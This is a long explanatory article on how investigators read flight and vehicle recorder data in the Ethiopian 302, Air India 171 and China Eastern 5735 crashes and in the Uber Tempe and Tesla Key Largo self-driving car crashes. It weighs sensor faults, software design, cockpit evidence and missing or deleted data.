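| 05:40:00 | Automatic nose-down trim for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots trim nose-up | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic nose-down trim | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots trim nose-up | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Automatic nose-down command | No movement |
| 05:43:11 | Pilots briefly trim nose-up twice | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic nose-down trim | 2.3 to 1.0 |

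After the last automatic command the nose fell to 40 degrees below the horizon, although the pilots were pulling back on their control columns.

The recorder shows the pilots trimming nose-up and pulling the column back. If they had commanded the dive, it should show them trimming nose-down or pushing the column forward. Pilot and automatic trim commands are recorded on separate channels, so an investigator can see that the pilots and the automatic system were giving opposing commands.

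A runaway motor, one kept turning by a stuck relay or a short circuit, would have moved the stabilizer without an automatic command, probably to the end of its travel. On flight 302 the stabilizer moved when the recorder registered a command and stopped when the command stopped. At 05:40:41, just after the first officer called for the cutout switches, the next automatic command produced no movement. The computer was still sending the command, but the motor could no longer carry it out.

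Pilots use "runaway" more loosely, for any trim movement they didn't ask for. Code7700, an aviation training site, says the Lion Air accident flight at first looks like a simple runaway. That describes what the crew faced, which a healthy motor responding to bad commands could also produce.

The commands also followed the rules of MCAS. On flight 302, the first command came five seconds after the autopilot disengaged. It moved the stabilizer by 2.5 units in 9 seconds, close to MCAS's maximum of 2.5 units in a little over 9 seconds. On the Lion Air flight, moving the flaps switched MCAS on and off. A random software error could have produced one of these matches but would be unlikely to produce all of them on two aircraft.

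### Which sensor was wrong

Two disagreeing sensors don't show which of them is faulty. Investigators can settle that by estimating the angle from other measurements. In steady flight with the wings level and little vertical wind:

angle of attack ≈ angle of the nose above the horizon − angle of climb

If the nose points 12 degrees up and the aircraft climbs at 5 degrees, the angle of attack is about 7 degrees, so a vane reading of 27 degrees would leave a residual of 20 degrees. The 74.5-degree reading from flight 302 can be recognised as false without careful calculation, because the wing would have stalled at a much smaller angle, yet the aircraft was climbing and gaining speed.

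The Ethiopian bureau reports that the left airspeed and altitude readings also began to differ from those on the right. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both measurements, so what look like three separate faults had a common source. The left stick shaker depended on the same angle-of-attack vane.

The pattern of a sensor's error can suggest its cause. The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read too high by a nearly constant amount, as a badly calibrated sensor would. KNKT concluded that a replacement sensor had a calibration error of 21 degrees. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), similar problems had affected the previous flight, after mechanics installed that sensor. The earlier crew used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An incomplete defect entry then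 left the fault uncorrected. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left and right readings agreed at first and then suddenly diverged, so something must have happened to the sensor in flight.

In both crashes, the software worked as designed on a false reading. This doesn't excuse the design, which let one sensor repeatedly move a powerful control. Boeing changed the design, and said in its statement on the Lion Air report that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed and only once in response to an erroneous reading, and that pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. The first rule alone should have kept MCAS off on both flights, because the sensors disagreed. This is good evidence, by the counterfactual test that accident investigators use, that relying on one sensor contributed to the crashes.

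### The dispute over the Ethiopian sensor

Ethiopian investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because the aircraft was American-made, agree on the role of MCAS but disagree about why the left sensor failed.

According to AirInsight's summary, the Ethiopian final report attributes the faulty readings to a failure of the heater that keeps ice from jamming the left vane, most likely because of an electrical or electronic problem. The recorder data offer some support for this, since a caution light for the anti-ice system came on about two seconds after the readings separated, and the left heater's status changed shortly afterwards. The investigators also found no physical sign of a bird strike, such as a dead bird near the flight path.

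The NTSB concluded that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It said it had given Ethiopian investigators evidence for this, but they left it out of their final report. Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* describes an analysis by Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor. Losing the vane would also break the heater's circuit, so a bird strike that broke off the vane would produce a heater warning. Collins estimated that hitting a bird of at least half a pound (about 226 grams) at 170 knots could snap the vane off. When Collins recreated the loss of a vane in a wind tunnel, the sensor's reading changed almost instantly and then behaved as it had on the flight.

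The heater warning therefore fits both explanations. Its timing doesn't help much, because recorders sample some status channels less often than others, and a gap of a few seconds may not show which part failed first. The jump to 74.5 degrees is more informative. A cold vane can freeze, but it wouldn't swing round in less than a second during a take-off in mild weather. An electrical explanation requires a fault that both disabled the heater and falsified the angle signal. That is possible in a single unit, but the wind-tunnel test showed that a missing vane alone produces the recorded pattern.

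The lack of a dead bird is weak evidence against a strike, because the search was partial and took place about a week after the crash, and nobody recovered the sensor. A strike is the better explanation on the available evidence, but it is inferred from the shape of a curve, and the test came from a company with an interest in showing that its sensor had not failed by itself.

The NTSB also objected to the Ethiopian inquiry's suggestion that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that, in the NTSB's view, appropriate crew management under the procedures of the time would have made recovery possible. WTOP (2022) adds that the board faulted the pilots' use of the manual controls and the airline's training. The NTSB also called the finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS misleading, because Boeing had informed all MAX operators about the system four months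 before the crash.

The recorder data can establish parts of this argument. The pilots' trim switches moved the stabilizer again at 05:43:11, so the motor must have been reconnected, which allowed the last MCAS command to take effect. According to the preliminary report, the first officer also said that manual trim was not working. The aircraft was flying at a speed where air pressure on the tail makes the hand wheel very hard to turn. The recorder data cannot directly show whether a better-trained crew would have slowed down earlier and regained control, because they cover only what happened on this flight.

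### What a fuel-switch entry means

The flight 302 investigators inferred the position of the trim cutout switches from the recorded trim command and the stabilizer's response. In the Air India and China Eastern cases, the flight recorder logged the position of the fuel switches, and investigators have to work out what led to it.

The Boeing 787 and 737 have one fuel switch per engine, just below or behind the thrust levers. Setting a switch to "run" lets fuel flow to the engine, and setting it to "cutoff" stops the fuel. Pilots normally use these switches on the ground to start engines and shut them down, and must pull a switch up before moving it. The 787 also has brackets on both sides of the switches to guard against an accidental knock, according to the German aviation site aero.de in *Indien* (2026).

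Moving a fuel switch changes an electrical signal that operates the fuel valves, and the flight recorder stores the signal's state. A recorded "cutoff" is therefore firm evidence about the signal, at least once falling engine speeds confirm it. To conclude that the switch itself moved, an investigator has to rule out an electrical fault. To conclude that a person moved it, they also have to rule out a failed lock. Even then, the recorded state would be the same whether the person reached for the wrong control, moved the switch out of habit, or meant to stop the engine.

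### Air India 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), which has the same name as Ethiopia's, released a preliminary report a month later. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026) and Skift's *Air India Crash* cover the first entries below, and the rest also come from the AAIB's report.

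| Time (UTC) | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 08:08:42 | It reaches 180 knots. Immediately afterwards the engine 1 switch goes from run to cutoff, and the engine 2 switch follows about a second later |
| 08:08:47 | Both engine cores are turning more slowly than minimum idle speed |
| 08:08:52 | The engine 1 switch returns to run |
| 08:08:56 | The engine 2 switch returns to run |
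| 08:09:05 | A pilot makes a mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording ends |

One engine began to recover after the switches returned to run. The other relit, but its core kept losing speed.

The order of the first entries matters because pilots who lose both engines have a reason to move these switches. Under the 787's emergency checklist, they move both to cutoff and back to run, which resets the engines for a restart. If the engines had failed first, their speeds should have dropped before the switches moved. According to the AAIB, the speeds began to fall from their take-off values after the switches moved to cutoff, as the fuel stopped. Unless the recorder's times are wrong, only the return to run looks like an attempt to restart the engines.

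The gap of about one second is consistent with a person moving one switch and then the other, but it is weaker evidence of this than it may seem. If a recorder samples each switch once a second, two changes recorded a second apart may have been almost simultaneous or nearly two seconds apart. A single electrical fault could then leave the same two entries.

The wreckage also doesn't show whether somebody moved the fuel switches to cutoff and back or a fault changed the signal while they stayed in run. Investigators found both switches in run, as they would expect in either case. A control's position in the wreckage may also differ from its position before impact. The thrust levers were found near idle, but the recorder had them at take-off power until impact, so the crash had probably moved them.

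#### The cockpit voice recording

According to the AAIB's report, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The report doesn't quote the exchange verbatim or identify which pilot said what, as Outlook India's *Air India Crash Probe 'At Fag End,' Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) notes. It draws no conclusion about the cause and assigns no blame, according to Fortune (2025).

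The question is evidence that one pilot thought the other had shut off the fuel. If he had looked down and seen the levers in cutoff, a fault confined to the wiring would be very unlikely. If he had only seen a message on the engine display, a wiring fault could have misled him too. The denial is hard to weigh because a pilot who had not touched the switches would deny it, but so might one who had moved them without realising or one who was lying.

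*Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, goes further than the AAIB. It says the voice evidence "confirms" that an action by one of the pilots interrupted the fuel. That may turn out to be right, but it is an inference. AsiaOne (2026) carries a Reuters report in which an unnamed source says US officials' early assessment was also that a pilot cut off the fuel. Neither claim is a finding of the investigation.

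The cockpit microphone could provide more independent evidence. Moving a locked switch makes a click, and analysts could compare any click on the recording with the times of the switch entries. A click at 08:08:42 would favour a moving lever over an electrical fault, though it would not show why the lever moved. Engine noise might hide the sound, so the absence of a click would be only weak evidence that the lever did not move.

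The AAIB told India's Supreme Court in July 2026 that it had prepared a transcript of the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind based on records and interviews. The AAIB has to look outside the flight data for evidence of intention, but conducting this study does not mean it has concluded that a pilot acted deliberately. The public may not be able to check the voice evidence, because the AAIB says the law absolutely forbids it to disclose the recording (Saxena, 2026, *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe*).

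#### Tests of the switches

A worn lock might let a fuel switch slip out of the RUN position. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a bulletin about fuel switches whose locking feature could disengage. AVweb reports that Air India had not done the suggested inspections on the crashed aircraft because the bulletin was only advisory. After the crash, the airline inspected the locks across its 787 and 737 fleets and said it found no problems.

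A test that found nothing wrong with a fuel switch was on an Air India 787 other than the crashed aircraft, as Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026) makes clear. In July 2026 several outlets, including Goel (2026) in *No fuel switch defect found in AI-171 crash probe*, mistakenly reported that the switch came from the crashed aircraft. The other 787's pilot had reported a possible defect on a flight from London to Bengaluru in February. According to the Safety Matters Foundation, an Indian group, the left switch twice failed to stay locked in run during engine start and moved towards cutoff.

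India's aviation regulator had the switch examined at the manufacturer's site in Seattle, which found no abnormality in the lock or in the notches that hold the switch in place. Khaleej Times' *India says no abnormality seen in Boeing 787 fuel switch* (2026) reports that an inspection of the whole thrust control module, which contains the switches, was still under way. The result weakens the one recent report of a slipping switch on a 787. It provides no direct evidence about the switches on flight 171, which could have had a different defect or none.

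Lock failure does not easily explain flight 171, because both switches would have had to slip within about a second of each other, and nobody has identified a jolt at that moment that could have moved them. According to aero.de, the head of the FAA said in July 2025 that he was very confident a mechanical problem with the fuel control unit was not to blame, and he also ruled out accidental movement. However, the FAA had certified the aircraft, and the AAIB has not published a finding on either point.

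#### The pilots' federation's challenge

The Federation of Indian Pilots, which represents about 6,000 pilots, disputes the sequence of events. It commissioned ten runs on a 787 full-flight simulator in Europe, as Chitra reported in June 2026 in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*. The federation concluded that the switches were probably in the run position for the first 11 seconds of the flight and that the engines failed before the crew touched the switches.

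The federation's argument rests on the relight. An engine can restart only if its core is turning fast enough, and both cores had dropped below minimum idle by 08:08:47. The auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that can help restart the main ones, was only opening its air inlet at 08:08:54 and would have needed most of another minute before it could help. The emergency wind turbine cannot turn an engine core. Engineers cited by Chitra say the airflow could have kept the engines turning fast enough at 250 to 300 knots, but the aircraft was at 180 knots and slowing. The federation therefore places the relight between 08:08:45 and 08:08:50, when the cores were still turning quickly and the engines' own computers could have attempted it with the switches in run.

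This would put the switches in run until about 08:08:50, eight seconds after the recorder shows the first one going to cutoff. The simulator can raise doubt about when the engines relit, but the switch states come from a separate channel, so an earlier relight time doesn't change them. The federation can be right only if the recorder stored false states or the AAIB misread their times.

A simulator also reproduces the engine behaviour programmed into it. Even one approved for airline training may be a poor guide to restarting two engines a few hundred feet above the ground, which crews never practise in a real aircraft. The AAIB doesn't claim a full restart, and an engine can relight but still turn too slowly to produce useful thrust.

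The federation's version can be tested. If the engines failed first, fuel flow and exhaust temperature should fall before 08:08:42. The wind turbine extends automatically after a loss of engine or electrical power, so airport video showing it extended before the switches moved would also support the federation. The AAIB holds the full recorder data but has released only selected values. In April 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition to make the underlying technical data public, according to Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026).

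That report also describes a second record, the memory in each engine's control computer, which is separate from the flight recorder and might show where the cutoff command came from. Investigators tested engine parts in April 2026 and went to France in May for work on the engine management unit. If that unit's memory also contains a cutoff command at 08:08:42, an error confined to the flight recorder becomes very unlikely. But both records may come from the same switch wiring, so their agreement would not prove that a lever had moved.

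On 30 November 2026 the federation asked the AAIB to examine an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022, which it says damaged a power distribution panel. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports that the federation did not claim the fire had caused the crash. The fire makes an electrical fault somewhat more plausible at the outset, but it would be much stronger evidence if someone could show how damage to that panel would change both fuel signals to cutoff, one after the other, and leave the recorder working.

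The government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the investigation was nearly finished and asked for two or three more weeks. The AAIB had expected to have a draft by early October. It has to send the draft to the other participating states, including the United States, for comments, which the government says could take 30 to 60 days (Hindustan Times, *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court*). At the beginning of December there was still no publication date (Eastern Eye, *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022*, 2026). The published findings establish that the switch states changed and the engines lost fuel, but not what caused the switch states to change.

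### China Eastern 5735

China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, crashed into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB analysed the flight recorder for the Chinese investigation and released its data in May 2026, after a public-records request. While the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet, both fuel switches went from run to cutoff, and the engine speeds then fell. AsiaOne reports that the switches moved simultaneously.

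As in the Air India data, the order of events is evidence against the engines having failed first. The China Eastern recorder also captured a steep dive and a 360-degree roll, with the control wheel turning back and forth. A fuel cutoff alone, even one caused by faulty switches, can't explain these movements, because an airliner that loses both engines at cruising height can still glide. At a typical glide ratio of about 15 to 1, a 737 at 29,000 feet (8.8 kilometres) could cover roughly 130 kilometres before reaching the ground.

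Aviation experts interviewed by WTOP (2026) think someone moved the fuel switches deliberately, because each switch must be released from its lock before it will move. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, said the control wheel movements suggested, though not conclusively, that one person was trying to counter another. A 737's two control wheels are normally linked, so a record of their position doesn't show who is turning them. One pilot trying to stop a roll could also turn the wheel one way and then the other. Force readings from each wheel would help if the two pilots were pulling in opposite directions.

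The flight recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet. On this aircraft it was powered by the engine-driven generators, so it stopped when the engines were shut down. The NTSB's report covers the 12 minutes before that point. The recorder captured nothing from the rest of the descent, when the aircraft appeared to recover briefly before diving again, so investigators lack the control positions that might show whether someone was trying to save the aircraft. The forward recorder on the Air India 787 had its own backup power and kept working until the crash.

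The China Eastern aircraft's cockpit voice recorder had a battery and kept recording. The NTSB did not release a transcript, because that decision belongs to the Chinese authorities. The NTSB said its own work had found no safety issues with the aircraft, and AVweb notes that it left any finding on cause to the Civil Aviation Administration of China, which leads the investigation. In March 2026, for the second year in a row, the Chinese regulator issued no progress report on the anniversary of the crash, and it has not published a final report.

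## Full and missing records in the Tempe and Key Largo car crashes

When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators had an almost complete log of what its software had detected and planned. After a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, the nearest equivalent to that log was missing for more than five years.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

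The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Static" means the software predicted the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path and the car's action |
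|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
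| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The driver takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

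The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car began to slow for a right turn at the next junction about a second and a half before it hit the woman. The planning entries show that the software had generated the plan to slow for that turn 3.6 seconds before impact. With only the speed column, an investigator might conclude that the car had started to brake for her.

### From sensor failure to design

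The log shows that the radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system tracked her until the crash. If the sensors had failed to detect her, the log should contain no object in her position, or one that appeared very late. The system also reported no sensor or system failures, but this is weaker evidence than the detections because a fault can go unreported, as the plaintiffs' expert argued about Toyota's throttle software.

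Poor sensor data could also have made the label keep changing, because data good enough to detect an object may not be good enough to identify it as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. If so, the data contained enough information to identify her, and the older software had failed to use it.

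Uber ran this test itself, on software it had changed in several ways since the crash. The result therefore can't show how much each change contributed. For that, investigators have to look at how the older software predicted movement:

1. It labelled an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".
2. It assigned the object a likely goal based on the label and location. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane, while "other" objects had no goal.
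3. It combined the goal with the object's previous positions, called its tracking history, to predict a path.
4. If the label changed, it discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new.

Each time the label changed, the software lost the woman's earlier positions, and it couldn't tell from a single position that she was crossing the road. When the label stayed the same for long enough, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles. It didn't give pedestrians a goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her observed movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

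The entries closely match these rules, with the prediction repeatedly returning to "static" after the label changed. Random sensor noise could explain why the labels changed, but discarding the history was a design choice.

The software also delayed emergency braking because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard, and the driver could take over, but it gave her no alert. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

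In the log, suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before. The design specified this behaviour, so investigators could explain why the car kept going without assuming a brake failure.

A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered less than the failure to predict her path. Braking that increased at 5 m/s³ would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking at once would have reduced the speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. The car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, or somewhat slower if the new braking had added to its existing slowdown. To stop in time within its limits, the car needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, roughly a second before the software recognised the danger.

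Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two companies said their radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so its results are probably optimistic.

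Most of this evidence came from companies with an interest in the outcome. Uber provided the data summary and a playback of the sensor data, and an Uber executive and a Volvo director belonged to the NTSB's automation group. Investigators compared Uber's speed and motion data with data from Volvo's separate control modules and found them consistent. The Volvo modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber's log. Uber is unlikely to have edited the log to protect itself, because the log shows six seconds of detections without a correct classification.

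Even this log has a gap at the end. At 0.2 seconds it records the plan to slow down, but a communication delay makes it unclear whether the car began to carry out the plan before the driver took the wheel.

### The safety driver

Uber's driving log shows when the driver steered and braked, but not why she acted so late. The NTSB looked for the reason in footage from a separate camera facing her, data from the tablet she used to report problems, and records from video-streaming services.

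The driver said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but according to the tablet data, she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. She also said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. Video from before the trip showed her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, outside the camera's view. Records that police obtained from the streaming services showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip.

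The safety driver in Tempe spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The streaming records don't prove that she was watching at any given moment, and the camera doesn't show what she was looking at. Together they are strong evidence that the phone was distracting her, because they came from different companies and devices.

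The operator could probably have seen the woman earlier than the car's forward video suggests. The woman appears on it only about 2 seconds before impact, but the camera's exposure and resolution made the road look darker than it was. Investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility much better than the recording implied. In a police test with the same car, an officer saw a person in similar dark clothing, standing near the traffic lane, from 637 feet away.

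The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The software had worked as designed, but the design relied on the driver to handle emergencies that the software would not.

### Key Largo: what the car recorded

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer the car and control its speed, but it required the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the Tahoe.

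The most detailed record was a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which contained camera images and data on what the software had recognised. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The software then planned a path through the Tahoe. Kushner (2026), in *Paint It Black*, adds that the software had identified the stop sign, the flashing red light and the end of the road. The car issued no forward collision warning, and its automatic emergency brake did not operate.

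As in Tempe, these detections are evidence against a complete sensor failure, but they do not show why the car failed to brake. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control and disabled automatic emergency braking. A Tesla representative also testified that in 2019 automatic emergency braking was not designed to operate in a T-junction collision. Either would explain the missing brake command. To find out whether pressing the accelerator made any difference, someone would have to run the same software on the same scene with the pedal released.

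If Tesla's account of the pedal is right, Autopilot was steering while McGee controlled the speed. Near the end, Autopilot displayed a prompt to take over, and Kushner puts the last alert 1.65 seconds before impact. McGee had also triggered 23 lockouts in three months, including one that night, by ignoring reminders to keep his hands on the wheel. Each lockout ended as soon as he put the car in park and back into drive.

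The car's phone data supported McGee's admission that he was distracted. He had been on a 13-minute call to an airline, which ended two seconds after the crash.

Both sides could find support in the recovered file. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it would travel 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. Hard braking at 0.9 g, begun immediately, would stop it in about 143 feet. A driver who took one second to react to a warning would have only 79 feet left and would still hit the Tahoe at about 40 mph. A warning at the moment of detection would probably have come too late to prevent the crash, though immediate automatic braking might have prevented it. An attentive driver could have responded to the stop sign and flashing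 light before then. These figures assume a constant speed before braking, good grip and accurate distances in the video.

### How the file disappeared

The file's history, as court documents and testimony describe it, has several stages:

1. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which sent back confirmation that they had received it.
2. The car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report that this was standard practice.
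3. In June 2019, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later said he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.
4. Tesla gave police phone and navigation data and one video. It told the plaintiffs that it had not received the snapshot.
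5. In October 2024, a hacker known as greentheonly, whom the plaintiffs had hired, copied the Autopilot computer's memory chip and found the snapshot.

He could recover it because deleting a file usually removes only the entry recording its location. The contents remain until the computer overwrites them. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering up the computer started automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk. The hacker therefore opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch the unit on and see what it contained.

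The hacker worked for one side and so was not an independent source. To guard against tampering, a former Secret Service computer specialist supervised the copying and gave each party an identical copy, so Tesla could check the result. Tesla's lawyer did not dispute the snapshot and relied on it at trial. The chip also held the server's confirmation that the file had arrived, which contradicted Tesla's statement that it never had.

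The reason Tesla did not produce the file is less certain. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, most likely as part of a large batch of files. Tesla's lawyer told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," which does not fit neatly with the manager's testimony. The lawyer later called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs' lawyers believed that Tesla had hidden the data. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

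### Benavides v. Tesla

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately.

The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate, so they did not need to show that anything in the car had broken. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a restriction on where Autopilot could operate, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused collisions by reacting to false hazards. Uber had given a similar reason for its one-second delay.

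The log can show that the car detected the Tahoe and did not brake. Deciding whether a reasonable manufacturer in 2019 should have made it brake requires evidence about alternative designs, which the log doesn't contain.

The missing file may also have affected the verdict. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the judge had wrongly admitted evidence about the data. In February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

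The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 2026 the plaintiffs defended the verdict, arguing that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

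### Reasons for missing data

A gap in a record supports no particular cause of a crash until an investigator knows why the gap exists. The odds calculation from the first section uses how likely the gap would be under each cause. If Tesla deleted a batch of old files without looking at them, it would have deleted this one whether its contents helped or harmed the company. The gap would then be equally likely under each cause, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

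If a company deleted files selectively, a missing file would be evidence that its contents harmed the company's case. Suppose the company deleted 50% of the files that harmed its case and 10% of the others (these figures are invented). A file's absence would then multiply the odds that it was harmful by five. To use that ratio, an investigator needs evidence that somebody knew what the file contained and chose to delete it.

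| Reason for the gap | Example | Evidence that can establish the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system never recorded the data | Volvo's driver-assistance module stored nothing about those features in Tempe, because they were off | Design documents, settings and records from similar cars |
| New data overwrote it | A recorder with a full memory replaces its oldest entries | Memory capacity and a history of when the unit had power |
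| The crash or failure destroyed it or stopped the recording | China Eastern's flight recorder lost power when the engines shut down | Damage, the power supply and the last entries |
| Someone holds it but won't release it | India's investigators will not disclose the Air India voice recording | Requests, refusals and proof that the data exists |
| An interested party supplied only part of it | A manufacturer provides some channels or a short period | The original log, independently decoded |

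The same gap can belong in different rows at different times. In Key Largo, the car recorded the snapshot, and its copy survived even though it had been marked for deletion and could have been overwritten. The plaintiffs knew that such files existed but couldn't get this one, so it looked to them like withheld data. The server confirmation ruled out a failed upload but did not show who had removed the server copy or why.

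Partial data can be harder to notice than missing data because it may look complete. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, addressed this problem in 2021 by decoding Tesla's logs without the company's help. It found that the cars stored much more data than investigators had known, including speed, accelerator position, steering angle, braking and the operation of Autopilot. Depending on how someone used the car, the data could go back more than a year.

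Tesla had answered earlier requests from the Dutch authorities with only the signals they asked for, over a specific period. The log files contained all the recorded signals, so a reading missing from Tesla's reply was no evidence that the car had not recorded it. The partial replies don't imply bad faith, since investigators can't request a channel they don't know exists.

The institute also used its method on a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a car that had braked suddenly. The decoded data showed that the driver had taken over within the expected reaction time after a warning. The collision happened because Autopilot had been following the other car too closely. A short extract covering only the warning and the driver's response would have left out the following distance and might have made the crash look like a case of slow reactions.

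### What cars now have to record

The US rule on event data recorders sets minimum standards for the devices but doesn't require cars to have one. It used to require 5 seconds of pre-crash data, at two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, and the published rule gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. The required data include speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on.

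UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a traffic lane without constant supervision. They must store an entry when the automated system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to about a second. The cars must have room for 2,500 entries, which corresponds to roughly six months of use under the regulation.

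| Question from the two crashes | US event data recorder | UN record of automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone pressing the brake or accelerator? | Gives the recorded pedal readings | Only if the action overrode the system |
| Was the automated system or the driver in control? | No | Yes |
| What did the software detect, and how did it classify it? | No | No |
| Why did the car not brake? | No | Shows whether an emergency manoeuvre began, but not why |
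| Was the driver watching the road? | No | No |

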